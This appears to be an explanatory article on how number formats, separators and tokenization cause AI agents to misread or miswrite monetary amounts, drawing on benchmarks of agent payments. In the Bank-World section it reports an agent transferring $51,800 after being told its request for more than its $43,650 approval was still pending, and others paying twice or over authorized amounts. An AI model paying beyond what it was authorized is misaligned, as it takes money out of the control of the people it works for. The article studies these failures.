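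How a program parses a number depends on the function and its settings. *price parser* documents another Python library for prices, and *NumericParser 0.9.6* documents one for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, which also has its own parsing functions. *2,5 ≠ 2,500* (2007) quotes a developer who entered "2,5" in US format and got 25. The French result below comes from Skeet, in *NET Decimal.Parse throws a FormatException when using period as thousand separator*.

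| Text | Function and setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.234 | NumericParser, default | 1.234 |
| 1.234 | NumericParser, thousands preferred | 1234 |
| $140.600 | price parser, decimal period | 140.600 |
| $140.600 | price parser, decimal comma | 140600 |
| +12.007 | Money Parser | 12007 |
| 1.099,98 | Babel, German | 1099.98 |
| 2,109,998 | Babel, German | error |
| 1.234,56 | .NET, French | error |
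| 1.234,56 | JavaScript's `parseFloat` | 1.234 |
| 2,5 | .NET, US | 25 |

The French setting rejects "1.234,56" because it requires a space between groups of digits. `parseFloat`, like `parseInt`, stops at the first character it can't parse, so it returns 1.234 without raising an error, even though the string has only one sensible reading.

.NET turns "2,5" into 25 because the US setting treats the comma as a grouping mark and ignores it, without checking the size of the groups. *C#'s double.Parse accepts non-numbers* (2025) reports that .NET still accepts commas around groups of any size, and even accepts "1,0". When a program ignores a decimal separator in this way:

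scale factor = 10^(digits after the separator)

A German price of "12,50" therefore becomes 1250, which is 100 times the correct amount. Someone who finds this payment in a log might suspect that the agent confused cents with euros.

Such faults can also make a model look worse than it is. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined scores on 250 school-level maths problems in 11 languages. GPT-5 had scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French. When they changed the scoring program to accept French number formats, the model's French score rose by ten percentage points. Correcting errors in the questions removed most of the remaining gap.

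The original scoring function deleted all commas and treated the period as a decimal mark. It turned "2.000" into 2 and "1.250,00" into 1.25. It would have returned 25000 for "1 250,00", which has a space between the groups, because it kept only the last number it found.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same fault in a program that scored Greek answers. The program treated the period, which is the Greek thousands separator, as a decimal point, so it read 114.200 as 114.2. It wrongly rejected five of the six answers that contained this separator. The researchers noticed this only when they audited the program for use in training, where it would have penalized the model for writing numbers the Greek way.

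### From a German invoice to a tool call

Suppose a German supplier emails an invoice for "1.250 EUR" and a customer asks an agent to pay it. The payment tool takes an amount in euros as a JSON number. JSON always uses a period for decimals and has no grouping separators, so the right arguments are:

```json
{ "amount": 1250, "currency": "EUR" }
```

The agent might read the invoice's 1.250 in the English way, tell the customer that it is paying €1.25, and send 1.25. Or it might tell the customer €1,250 but copy the digits from the invoice, sending `"amount": 1.250`, which JSON also treats as 1.25. Both are representation errors, and both leave the supplier with a thousandth of the price. Only the message to the customer shows whether the agent misread the invoice or miswrote the argument. If the tool took amounts in cents, the right number would be 125000, and an agent that had misread the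 invoice would send 125, which is also a valid integer.

Strict mode might even hide a mistake here. If the invoice listed "1.250,00 EUR" and the agent copied the amount into the number field, the result would be invalid JSON, which a program would normally reject. In strict mode the model can't write ",00" after the number, so it might stop at 1.250 instead, and the payment of €1.25 would go through.

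If the amount is a string, as in PayPal's interface, the agent can send "1.250" and let the tool interpret it. A parser with a German setting returns 1250, while `parseFloat` returns 1.25. If the schema specifies a decimal period, the agent made the error. If the schema doesn't specify a number format, the agent copied the amount from the invoice correctly and the software parsed it incorrectly, though whoever wrote the schema shares the blame.

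An agent can often tell from the rest of the invoice whether a net price of "1.250 EUR" means 1250 or 1.25 euros. For example, if the next lines give 19% tax of 237,50 EUR and a total of 1.487,50 EUR, the total can only sensibly mean 1487.50 euros, which fits a net price of 1250 but not 1.25. The currency alone isn't enough, because an Irish supplier also charges euros but uses English notation.

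### Arithmetic in six number formats

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how well models calculate with numbers in different formats. They wrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in six formats and gave them to four large models and five small ones. The large models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, all older than the current frontier models.

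Each model answered questions under four conditions. The first accepted answers in any format, and the other three required the same format as the question. The prompt gave no help in the second condition, named the decimal and grouping separators in the third, and included two worked examples in the fourth.

The models did best in the US format and worst when the comma and period swapped roles, as in German. Two worked examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%. The researchers also fitted a regression to separate the effects of the format, the prompt, the operation and the length of the numbers. Its coefficients apply to the odds of a right answer, meaning the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one:

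new odds = old odds × e^coefficient

| Change | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| From 922,436.38 to 922.436,38 | −2.259 | 0.10 |
| To 922 436,38 | −1.460 | 0.23 |
| To 9,22,436.38 (Indian grouping) | −1.342 | 0.26 |
| To 922'436,38 | −1.278 | 0.28 |
| To 922 436.38 | −0.991 | 0.37 |
| Answer must keep the format | −0.793 | 0.45 |
| Same, with the separators named | −0.075 | 0.93 |
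| Same, with two worked examples | +1.694 | 5.4 |

For example, a model that is right 90% of the time in the US format has odds of 9 to 1. Swapping the comma and period cuts those odds to about 0.94 to 1, or 48% accuracy.

Rarity in training text doesn't fully explain the ranking. In the researchers' sample of four training datasets, the format with apostrophes made up 2% of formatted numbers and the German format nearly 7%, yet the models did better with apostrophes. An apostrophe has no other role in a number, whereas the German format swaps the familiar meanings of the comma and the period. Reddy and colleagues add that many of the period-separated groups in training text are internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

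Naming the separators seems to have helped more than Reddy and colleagues suggest when they call its effect negligible. Their coefficient of −0.075 apparently measures the difference from the first condition, where any format counted, because that is the only condition without a coefficient of its own. Compared with having to keep the format without help, naming the separators multiplied the odds of a correct answer by e^(0.793 − 0.075), or about 2, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 67%. By the same calculation, two worked examples would raise the same 50% to 92%, so they are still a much better remedy.

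When answers in any number format counted as correct, most models did well, although they were generally less accurate than in the US format. So part of the loss came from writing the format, not from reading it. This is encouraging for tool calls that use JSON numbers, because the agent has to read the invoice's format but never write it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and still did badly on formatted numbers. The researchers suspect that the way it splits digits into tokens contributed. The result remains odd, because the model scored at least 98.8% in every language on Peter and colleagues' corrected problems.

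It is hard to say how many of the remaining errors were misreadings. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-4o's failures in the German format were counted as arithmetic errors, but that category can include misreadings. In one of the researchers' examples, 922.436,38 + 4.359, the right answer is 926.795,38. A model that read the point in 4.359 as a decimal point would answer 922.440,739, and its mistake would be put in the same category.

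In the same study, accuracy fell by 66% to 87% on average when the problems used digits from 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari. The large models could mostly read these digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, converted 92% of a set of such numbers into ordinary digits. An agent could convert the digits before calculating. Listing each digit's ordinary equivalent in the prompt helped most in the experiment.

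### Words that stand for different powers of ten

English has a new name for every three zeros above a thousand. Indian English has one for every two, and Chinese for every four:

| Word | Value | In English |
|---|---|---|
| wan (万) | 10^4 | ten thousand |
| lakh | 10^5 | a hundred thousand |
| crore | 10^7 | ten million |
| yi (亿) | 10^8 | a hundred million |
| billion (English) | 10^9 | a billion |
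| Billion (German), billón (Spanish) | 10^12 | a trillion |

The German word for 10^9 is *Milliarde*. An agent that translated a budget of "2 billion" as "2 Billionen" would make it 1,000 times too large. Older British texts also use "billion" for 10^12, so knowing a document's language isn't always enough to tell which number is meant.

Indian digit grouping follows the names lakh and crore, so 1,50,000 is one lakh and fifty thousand. A parser that deletes commas handles this correctly, and Money Parser turns "₹1,50,087.99" into 150087.99. A parser that requires groups of three would reject it. A model might regroup the digits and read 1,50,000 as one and a half million.

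An agent can also start with the wrong number if it works from a transcript of speech. *SpeakPay* (2026) adapted a speech recognition model to Nepali payment commands. In 25 of 60 test recordings, the model got exactly one number wrong, most often by adding or dropping zeros, so that 650000 became 65000. The researchers suggest that the model confused number words such as *hajaar* (thousand) and *laakh* (hundred thousand).

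### How well models translate large numbers

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested nine open models on ten kinds of number from real business texts in English and Chinese. Numbers with large units such as "billion" or yi were the hardest overall. On average, the models translated 81.9% of them correctly into Chinese and 78.0% into English. One old model, BLOOMZ-7B-MT, sharply lowered the average for translation into English because it scored only 11.1%. The other eight averaged 86%, and the best, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reached 98.9%.

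Many of the errors were by a factor of exactly ten. In one sample sentence, Llama 3.1 8B translated a company's revenue of 1000 yi dollars ($100 billion) as $10 billion. Two larger models translated a profit of 5000 wan dollars ($50 million) as $500 million. Llama 3.1 405B got both right but turned assets of $350 billion into $3.5 trillion. Chinese units step by four zeros and English units by three, so a translator usually has to move the decimal point as well as change the word. These models put it one place too far left or right.

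Giving the models conversion rules usually helped only a little. Tang and colleagues then had a model pick out the matching numbers in the original and the translation, and used ordinary code to convert and correct them. This raised the scores of three weak models to between 93% and 96%, because the models no longer had to do the arithmetic.

These models are now old, and there seems to be no comparable test of wan and yi on current frontier models. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) is the closest successor, and tested five small models on numbers, dates and times in English and German. The best, Qwen3-4B, scored 92.2% when translating numbers into German and 87.9% into English. Each item earned one point for the right value and one for the right format, so these scores don't show how many numbers were off by a factor of 1,000.

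Kaye also tried stating the separator rules in the prompt. This raised the average across all models and kinds of data from 50.3% to 53.3%, a gain below Kaye's threshold for significance. When the prompt also specified British English or German as used in Germany, the gain was four points, which was above the threshold. Qwen3-4B already did well on numbers, and the rules did not consistently help it.

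Frontier models have improved quickly on a related task, turning digits into words. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages with their own number words, so that no model could have seen them in training. They gave each model a few dozen examples per language and tested it on 500 other numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 made no mistakes in four languages, and Li and Sproat traced its apparent mistakes in the other two to faults in their test.

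This suggests that a current frontier model could learn an unfamiliar system such as lakh and crore from a short explanation. But the numbers tested went only up to 999,999, which is less than a crore or a yi, and the task was to turn digits into words, while an agent reading an invoice has to turn words into digits.

Tests of whole agents have so far provided little evidence about separators. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran five frontier models as agents in 23 languages and analysed 1,600 failures. They classed only 3% to 5% of each model's failures as explicitly related to language, and most of these involved misused tools, for example arguments in the wrong language. However, the analysed failures came from tasks in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil, which all normally use a decimal period.

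## How models and software handle long numbers

Interfaces for digital tokens avoid confusion over commas and periods by using no separators, so 1.5 ether becomes 1500000000000000000. One extra or missing zero changes the amount by a factor of ten. Language models process long numbers in pieces, and how they split a number affects how well they calculate with it and perhaps how well they copy it. Ordinary software can also alter a long number after the model has written it correctly.

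### Three ways to split 1234567

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into text tokens. Tokenizers differ in how they split long numbers:

| Method | Text tokens for 1234567 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 |
| Groups of three from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Trinity Large |

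Claude models probably group digits in threes from the left. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used Anthropic's token counter on numbers of up to 40 digits. In September 2026, the token count for two Claude models rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on, as it would with this grouping.

Left grouping hides place value. In 1234567, the text token 123 stands for 1,230,000. With one more digit at the end, as in 12345678, the same text token stands for 12,300,000:

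value of the first group = 123 × 10^(number of digits that follow)

The place value of a written number's first digit depends on how many digits follow, since 1 can be the start of 10 or of 1,000,000. Grouping digits in threes from the right limits the ambiguity, because each token then counts ones, thousands or millions. If the groups start from the left, 123 might count thousands, ten-thousands or hundred-thousands.

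In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) built a small calculator into Llama 3.1 8B. They first aligned numbers by their last digit, as people do on paper, but the model had serious trouble identifying each digit's place value. Aligning the numbers by their first digit solved the problem.

According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), Arcee AI's Trinity Large model groups digits from the right because of earlier research on arithmetic. The tokenizer must therefore find the end of a number before it can place the first boundary. An early version took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits, until the developers changed how it searched.

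### How commas improved addition

Arcee followed research by Singh and Strouse (2024), whose *Tokenization counts* was the first systematic study of how digit grouping affects arithmetic in large commercial models. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, and included up to eight solved examples in each prompt. OpenAI's tokenizer groups digits from the left, but a comma always gets its own token, so writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 forces the groups to start from the right.

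With eight examples, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, as in 8#302#080, worked about as well, so the gain was not only due to commas being a familiar format. Separators that grouped digits from the left didn't help, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the gain.

The errors followed a pattern. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers added. When the answer was longer, its accuracy without commas fell to about 8%. One of these problems splits like this:

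```
without commas:  830|208|0  +  352|945|6  =  118|315|36
with commas:     8|302|080  +  3|529|456  =  11|831|536
```

Without commas, the extra digit moves every boundary in the answer by one place, so 118 no longer corresponds to 830 and 352. In nearly all of its wrong answers to such problems, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. An answer like this has the right length and is off by less than 1%, so this kind of error is unlikely to explain a payment ten times too large.

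When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. The gap between the two groupings was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. They suggest larger models are better at overcoming an awkward grouping.

### Whether single digits are better

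Splitting numbers into single digits would prevent boundaries from shifting in this way. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit splitting consistently improved arithmetic. But in comparisons of large commercial models, those that split numbers this way are not clearly better.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models and model configurations to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. All but one became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made some mistakes at 20 digits. Many errors were misalignments, in which the answer began as it would if one number had been shifted out of line with the other. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5679006.

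Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned digits by three places, the length of their text tokens. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which appear to use single-digit tokens, most often misaligned them by one place. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no shorter group at the end. But the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on formatted numbers and was the only model with single-digit tokens.

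One possible reason is that longer text tokens leave fewer places to keep track of. A 19-digit number is 19 text tokens in one system and seven in the other. But companies' models also differ in size and training, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about tokenization itself. (A more radical approach, as in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), turns each number into one text token.)

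The other common mistake was a wrong carry in a column where the digits added up to 9 or 10. These slips seemed to occur roughly independently. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability p, and a problem has n of them, then:

probability of no carry mistake = (1 − p)^n

About a fifth of columns are borderline in this way, so a sum of two 19-digit numbers has around four such columns. Carry mistakes usually change the answer only slightly. Misalignment is more dangerous, because an agent that misaligned two balances by three places when adding them would treat one as 1,000 times its real size.

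Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code avoided the decline. It usually calculated the sum with a short Python script and was right almost every time. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the script or miscopied the result. There seems to be no comparable test of the newest models. Claude's tokenizer apparently still grouped digits from the left in September 2026, so the cause remains, but a current agent that does its arithmetic in code should rarely be affected.

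### One zero too many in 1.5 ether

Agents can leave arithmetic to code, but they still have to copy numbers into their tool calls. With ether's 18 decimals, 1.5 ether is 15 followed by 17 zeros, or 19 digits in all. A tokenizer that groups from the left would produce these text tokens:

| What the agent writes | Text tokens | Digits | Amount in ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right number | 150 000 000 000 000 000 0 | 19 | 1.5 |
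| One zero missing | 150 000 000 000 000 000 | 18 | 0.15 |
| One zero extra | 150 000 000 000 000 000 00 | 20 | 15 |
| One group missing | 150 000 000 000 000 0 | 16 | 0.0015 |
| One group extra | 150 000 000 000 000 000 000 0 | 22 | 1,500 |

The strings for 0.15, 1.5 and 15 ether share their first six text tokens and differ only at the end. If the model miscounts the identical groups in the middle by one, the amount changes by a factor of 1,000. A model that reads one digit per text token has 17 identical text tokens to count, but each one it miscounts changes the amount by only a factor of ten.

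A type check accepts all five strings, and the wallet's balance can block only the larger ones. For some arguments, the danger is a number that is too small. For example, an agent swapping one digital token for another usually specifies the smallest amount it will accept in return. If this minimum is missing a zero, the trade can go through at a tenth of the worst rate the user would have allowed.

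Such errors are hard to spot, even in a test of this skill. *Intent2Tx* (2026) tests whether models can turn plain-language requests into Ethereum transactions. One sample request asks for at least 153.71 million units of a token. The minimum in the reference answer has 28 digits, which is 1.537 billion units at the usual 18 decimals. Unless the token has 19 decimals, the request and the reference answer differ by a factor of ten.

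### How well models copy and count digits

No published error rate seems to exist for copying amounts like these into tool calls. The closest experiments use longer texts. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer and as they became more repetitive.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) likewise found that frontier models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. In a random string, the last few characters usually show the model where it is in the original. In a row of identical characters, every position looks the same, so the model has no such cue for when to stop. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 with reasoning switched off sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few and sometimes none. Across all lengths, it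 returned 112 empty answers, none of them for random strings.

Amounts in atomic units are a bad case in this respect because they are often mostly zeros. But a row of 17 is far shorter than a row of 300, and models count short sequences well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20. The 2-billion-parameter model was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96%, and the 9-billion model 100%.

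Mistakes reappear in much longer lists. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that once lists grew too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of its 47 wrong counts were exactly 100 too low. It might report 197 items when there were 297. The last digit was usually right, so the model may have miscounted the hundreds in its reasoning. Ordinary payments have too few digits for this to happen.

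Numbers with varied digits appear to be easier. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to copy lists of decimals, each about 28 digits long, into Python code. With 100 numbers to copy, 44% of runs were perfect in one batch and 39% in another, but results varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B was perfect in all of its roughly 200 runs, or about 20,000 numbers, while six of the 11 models never produced a perfect list.

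No model had a perfect run with 300 or 500 numbers. Much of this decline came from models stopping early or writing code that contained none of the numbers, rather than from getting digits wrong. The scoring program checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the output, so it would have missed an extra digit at the end of a number, the mistake that would turn 1.5 ether into 15.

These results suggest that a capable model will copy a single 19-digit amount correctly nearly every time. They don't show whether it fails once in a thousand payments or once in a million. An agent that starts from "1.5" can avoid the problem by having code multiply by 10^18 and pass the result directly to the payment tool, so the model never has to write the zeros.

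### Correct numbers that software changes

A wrong number in a payment record may not be the model's mistake, because other programs handle a tool call before it takes effect. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied shell commands from real coding sessions. On Windows, Claude Code's command tool altered 12% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. The changes affected things like backslashes, not numbers.

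People investigating such failures can easily misidentify the cause. Yang and colleagues collected 102 failed commands for which two human annotators agreed on the cause, though later evidence corrected some of their labels. Software had altered the command in 56 of these cases. An AI judge that read the full record of each session attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model. The record contained the command the model had written and the resulting error, but not the altered command.

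For long numbers, the usual fault is a limit on precision. Many programs, including those written in JavaScript, store JSON numbers as 64-bit floating point. This format has 53 bits of precision, so it can store every integer up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Beyond that it skips some:

gap between stored integers = 2^(k − 52), for numbers from 2^k to 2^(k+1)

Just above 2^53, adjacent double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. According to the JSON standard, as worded in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, programs that use double precision are sure to agree on an integer only if its absolute value is less than 2^53.

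Suppose an agent sends 1234567890123456789 atomic units, or about 1.23 ether. Between 2^60 and 2^61, stored integers are 256 apart, and the nearest one to this amount is 1234567890123456768. The recipient gets 21 fewer atomic units, worth about four trillionths of a cent at the price of ether in February 2026. Rounding to the nearest stored integer never changes a number by more than about one part in nine quadrillion. A transfer could still fail if the agent tried to send its whole balance and the software rounded the amount up.

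Floating-point numbers often store round amounts exactly. In wei, every multiple of a tenth of an ether up to 1,180 ether has an exact floating-point value, so limited precision can't explain a payment of 15 ether in place of 1.5. Other software faults can change the magnitude. A program may read only the first digit of 1e+21, or an integer may overflow. In Java, multiplying 20 by 10^18 as 64-bit integers gives about 1.55 × 10^18 without an error, so 20 ether would become 1.55.

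The precision limit is a greater danger to identifiers, such as order or post numbers, because changing an identifier's last digits makes it refer to something else. X's developer documentation gives the example of 10765432100123456789, which JavaScript prints as 10765432100123458000. The difference of 1,211 would hardly matter in an amount of this size, but an agent trying to delete the post with the first number would get an error or, if another post had the second number, delete that post instead. X therefore recommends storing these identifiers as strings or 64-bit integers, and the current version of its interface returns them as strings.

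The limit can also make a correct command look wrong. In *JavaScript runtime has an off-by-one bug*, Bhayani (2025) asked Claude Code to print 348555896224571969. The shell received the right number, but the screen showed 348555896224571970 because the display code had converted it to floating point. Someone checking only the screen might think the model had miscopied the number.

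## How often agents pass wrong amounts

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents send a payment in the wrong unit. In the most recent large test of agents that spend money, 175 of 960 runs failed, but none of the labelled causes was a unit error. The closest thing to a direct count is from an experiment with a lending agent. The developer accidentally deleted the unit from a prompt, and the model then read cents as euros in half of the ordinary applications.

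### Twelve models that bought data

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 80 payment tasks. In each task, an agent had to buy data from simulated sellers within a budget, answer a question and submit an expense report. It paid tiny sums in USDC through x402. In one published task, most purchases cost $0.001 and the whole budget was $0.024. Some sellers set traps, such as asking the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. A program compared the charges on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report.

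| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Paid twice | 55 |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
| Wrong or untraceable data, or a failed delivery reported as received | 12 |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Did not finish | 8 |

The two largest causes, paying twice and paying more than the listed price, look like judgment errors. An agent that pays twice can have the right price but fail to account for its earlier payment. An agent that pays more than the listed price has usually accepted an inflated quote without checking it against the list.

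Some of the 25 wrong answers could be unit errors, but Chen and colleagues don't break them down. One task gave the number of shares in thousands and asked for a company's value in millions of dollars. An agent that overlooked the word "thousands" would report a value 1,000 times too small, and one that multiplied price by shares without converting the result would report a value 1,000 times too large, though neither mistake would affect a payment.

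It is also unclear how much the payments tested unit handling. Chen and colleagues give all prices and budgets in dollars and don't say whether the agents saw dollars or atomic units. In x402, the seller writes the price, so a misreading normally affects whether the agent buys but not what it pays. The lack of payments in the wrong unit may therefore be due more to the payment method than to the models.

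### What zero errors in 80 tasks proves

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also made none, but each completed 78 tasks.

Suppose an agent makes a money error in a share p of tasks, independently. Then:

probability of no errors in n tasks = (1 − p)^n

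If an agent has probability p of making a money error on each task, its chance of completing 80 tasks without one falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. A clean record on 80 tasks therefore rules out error rates above about 3.7% with 95% confidence. For n tasks, this limit is approximately 3/n, or 3/80 here. An agent that made a money error in one task out of 30 on average would still have about a 7% chance of a clean record.

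Combining the five models gives 400 error-free runs and an upper bound of 0.75% on the error rate. This bound is too optimistic because the five models were chosen after the fact for having made no errors, and all five did the same 80 tasks.

The assumption of independence is a particular problem for unit errors, because an agent that mistakes cents for dollars in one call to a tool will probably do so again when it reads the same description in the next call. All 80 tasks used the same payment method, so the benchmark may be closer to one trial than to 80 as a test of whether an agent understands denominations.

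### How rare errors can still be expensive

Even a very low error rate can be costly if each error is large. In a hypothetical company, a share p of the agent's payments are k times too large, and the errors affect large and small payments equally often. The company then spends (1 − p) + pk times what it intended, so:

expected overpayment = p(k − 1)

If one payment in a thousand is 100 times too large, the company overpays by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9% of its intended spending. The table gives the same calculation for other factors. The last column gives the number of independent, error-free payments needed to show that the expected overpayment is below 1%, calculated with the 3/n rule.

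| Size of each error | Overpayment if p = 0.1% | Clean payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.1% | 300 |
| 10 times | 0.9% | 2,700 |
| 100 times | 9.9% | 29,700 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 299,700 |

A duplicate payment costs the buyer one extra payment, while a hundredfold error costs 99 extra, so duplicates would have to be 99 times as common to cost the same in total. A benchmark with 80 tasks is much better at finding duplicates than hundredfold errors.

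Payments that are too small barely offset the ones that are too large. If one payment in a thousand is a hundredth of the right size, the company pays only about 0.1% less in total, and it still owes the difference.

The formula gives an expected overpayment of more than 360% at the 3.7% bound. A perfect score on 80 tasks therefore doesn't rule out an agent that spends, on average, over four times what it should. Nobody has reason to think that the best models are this bad, and a budget or account balance would stop many of the overpayments.

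### A lending agent that read cents as euros

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) used a simulated lender to test software that records and checks agents' decisions. A language model extracted the details of each loan application, with the amount in euro cents, and in a separate step recommended whether to approve the loan. To see what would happen if the model didn't know the lender's €5,000 limit, Arslan removed the sentence that stated it. That sentence turned out to be the only one in the prompt that gave the unit.

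The model then declined 10 of 20 ordinary applications because it read the cents as euros. The extracted amount seemed to be 100 times what the applicant had asked for, so the model treated the application as inconsistent. When Arslan put the unit back but still left out the limit, the model declined none of the 20 for this reason. These ten cases were representation errors, because each case is classified by the first number that went wrong.

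Arslan used the same 20 applications each time, so this is good evidence that leaving out the unit matters, but it is weaker evidence about the rate. Ten out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and none out of 20 with a true rate of up to 14%. Arslan tested only one model, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which is much less capable than the best current agents. A frontier model might have noticed that the two amounts differed by a factor of exactly 100 and worked out why.

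The amount field was apparently called `amount_minor`. If this name was in the model's input when it made its recommendation, the word "minor" wasn't enough to identify the unit.

### Wrong payments at a simulated bank

The agents in Chen and colleagues' test handled fractions of a cent. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four frontier models on 50 banking tasks with more ordinary sums. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in total. The paper gives the right and wrong amounts for several failures, so readers can check them for signs of a unit error.

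In five of eight attempts at an equipment loan task, Claude Opus 5.5 paid two suppliers their full remaining balances of $19,200 and $13,600, when the bank had authorized instalments of exactly 35%, or $6,720 and $4,760. Opus misjudged how much to pay at that point. The error resembles a conversion mistake because both payments were 2.86 times the authorized amount, and a wrong unit or exchange rate would also multiply both by the same factor.

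The other published amounts don't resemble unit errors either, since none is off by a factor close to 10 or 100. Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, after reading that its revised request was still pending. In 23 attempts at another task, the models deducted the same fees twice, and the customer received $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09.

Rupawalla describes only selected failures, so unit errors may also have occurred. But these failures show that frontier models still often pay wrong amounts for other reasons. An investigator who finds a wrong payment by such a model probably shouldn't start by assuming the unit was wrong.

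### Earlier studies of wrong arguments

Several studies have counted wrong arguments in tool calls more generally. To get a rate for unit errors from them, one would need:

unit errors per call = wrong values per call × share of wrong values caused by a unit

The studies give the first factor at best.

Phare, by Le Jeune and colleagues, includes 340 requests containing information that the model had to convert into the form a tool expected. Some involved pounds and kilograms or different currencies, while others required a postal code for a city or coordinates for a town. In one sample answer, the model copied a search radius of 2.8 kilometres correctly but gave the wrong coordinates for the town of Kumbo. The results combine all these conversions, so they don't show whether unit conversions were harder than geographic ones.

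The scoring also didn't show how large the errors were. It accepted numbers within 5% of the right value and normally failed the rest, so a parcel weight entered 10% too high counted the same as one entered 100 times too high.

All 17 models in that study were of the older kind that doesn't reason before answering. Giskard (2025), the company behind Phare, later tested reasoning models too and found no statistically significant advantage overall. But that comparison also covers topics such as bias and harmful content, so reasoning may still have helped with conversions, as it did in the currency experiments.

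In *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) automatically generated test cases for 88 tools from three business applications and rewrote them as plain-language requests. They compared two models on 629 of these cases. Mistral Large passed a wrong value in 18% of cases and a wrong type in 20%, while Llama 3.1 405B did so in 44% and 45%. A single case could count towards both error types.

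These rates include many errors that have nothing to do with quantities. In one example, the model wrote "priority" where the tool expected "Priority", and put the number 100 in quotation marks. Wrong values became more common as the requests sounded more natural, rising from 8% for the stiffest requests in the comparison to 31% for the most fluent. Tests whose requests list every parameter mechanically may therefore underestimate how often agents pass wrong values with real users.

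Other studies report what share of an agent's errors involved a wrong value, not how often the agent passed one. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 1,024 conversations with one to four related requests each. Wrong values made up 15.5% of GPT-4o's errors but only 0.9% of those of Gorilla OpenFunctions, a model specialized in tool calls. Gorilla wasn't better at filling in values, but it seldom got as far as a wrong one because nearly 99% of its errors concerned the tool itself, such as calling the wrong tool.

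The same caution applies to *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), which analysed failures by three models on customer-service tasks. Wrong arguments accounted for 20.4% of failures, and failure to take a required action accounted for 70.3%. Wrong arguments made up 33.9% of failures for an airline and 25.9% for a telehealth service, but those arguments include things like appointment types and provider numbers. The agents also had software that listed the facts from earlier tool results and blocked some calls that broke company rules, so agents without it might fail in other proportions.

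More recent classifications of errors still have no separate class for units. In *Agent Seer* (2026), the main fault in 223 of 360 faulty sets of arguments was an inaccurate value, compared with 35 for a wrong format and 31 for a wrong type. *PluginEval* (2026) has a separate class for errors in dates and times, but it would count an amount in the wrong currency with all other incorrect values.

### Whether errors make actions larger or smaller

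There is also no measurement of what share of unit errors would make an action larger. In Arslan's experiment, all ten misreadings made the amount seem too large, but they could only stop a loan. The model recommended a decision and didn't set the payment amount, so no misreading could increase the sum paid.

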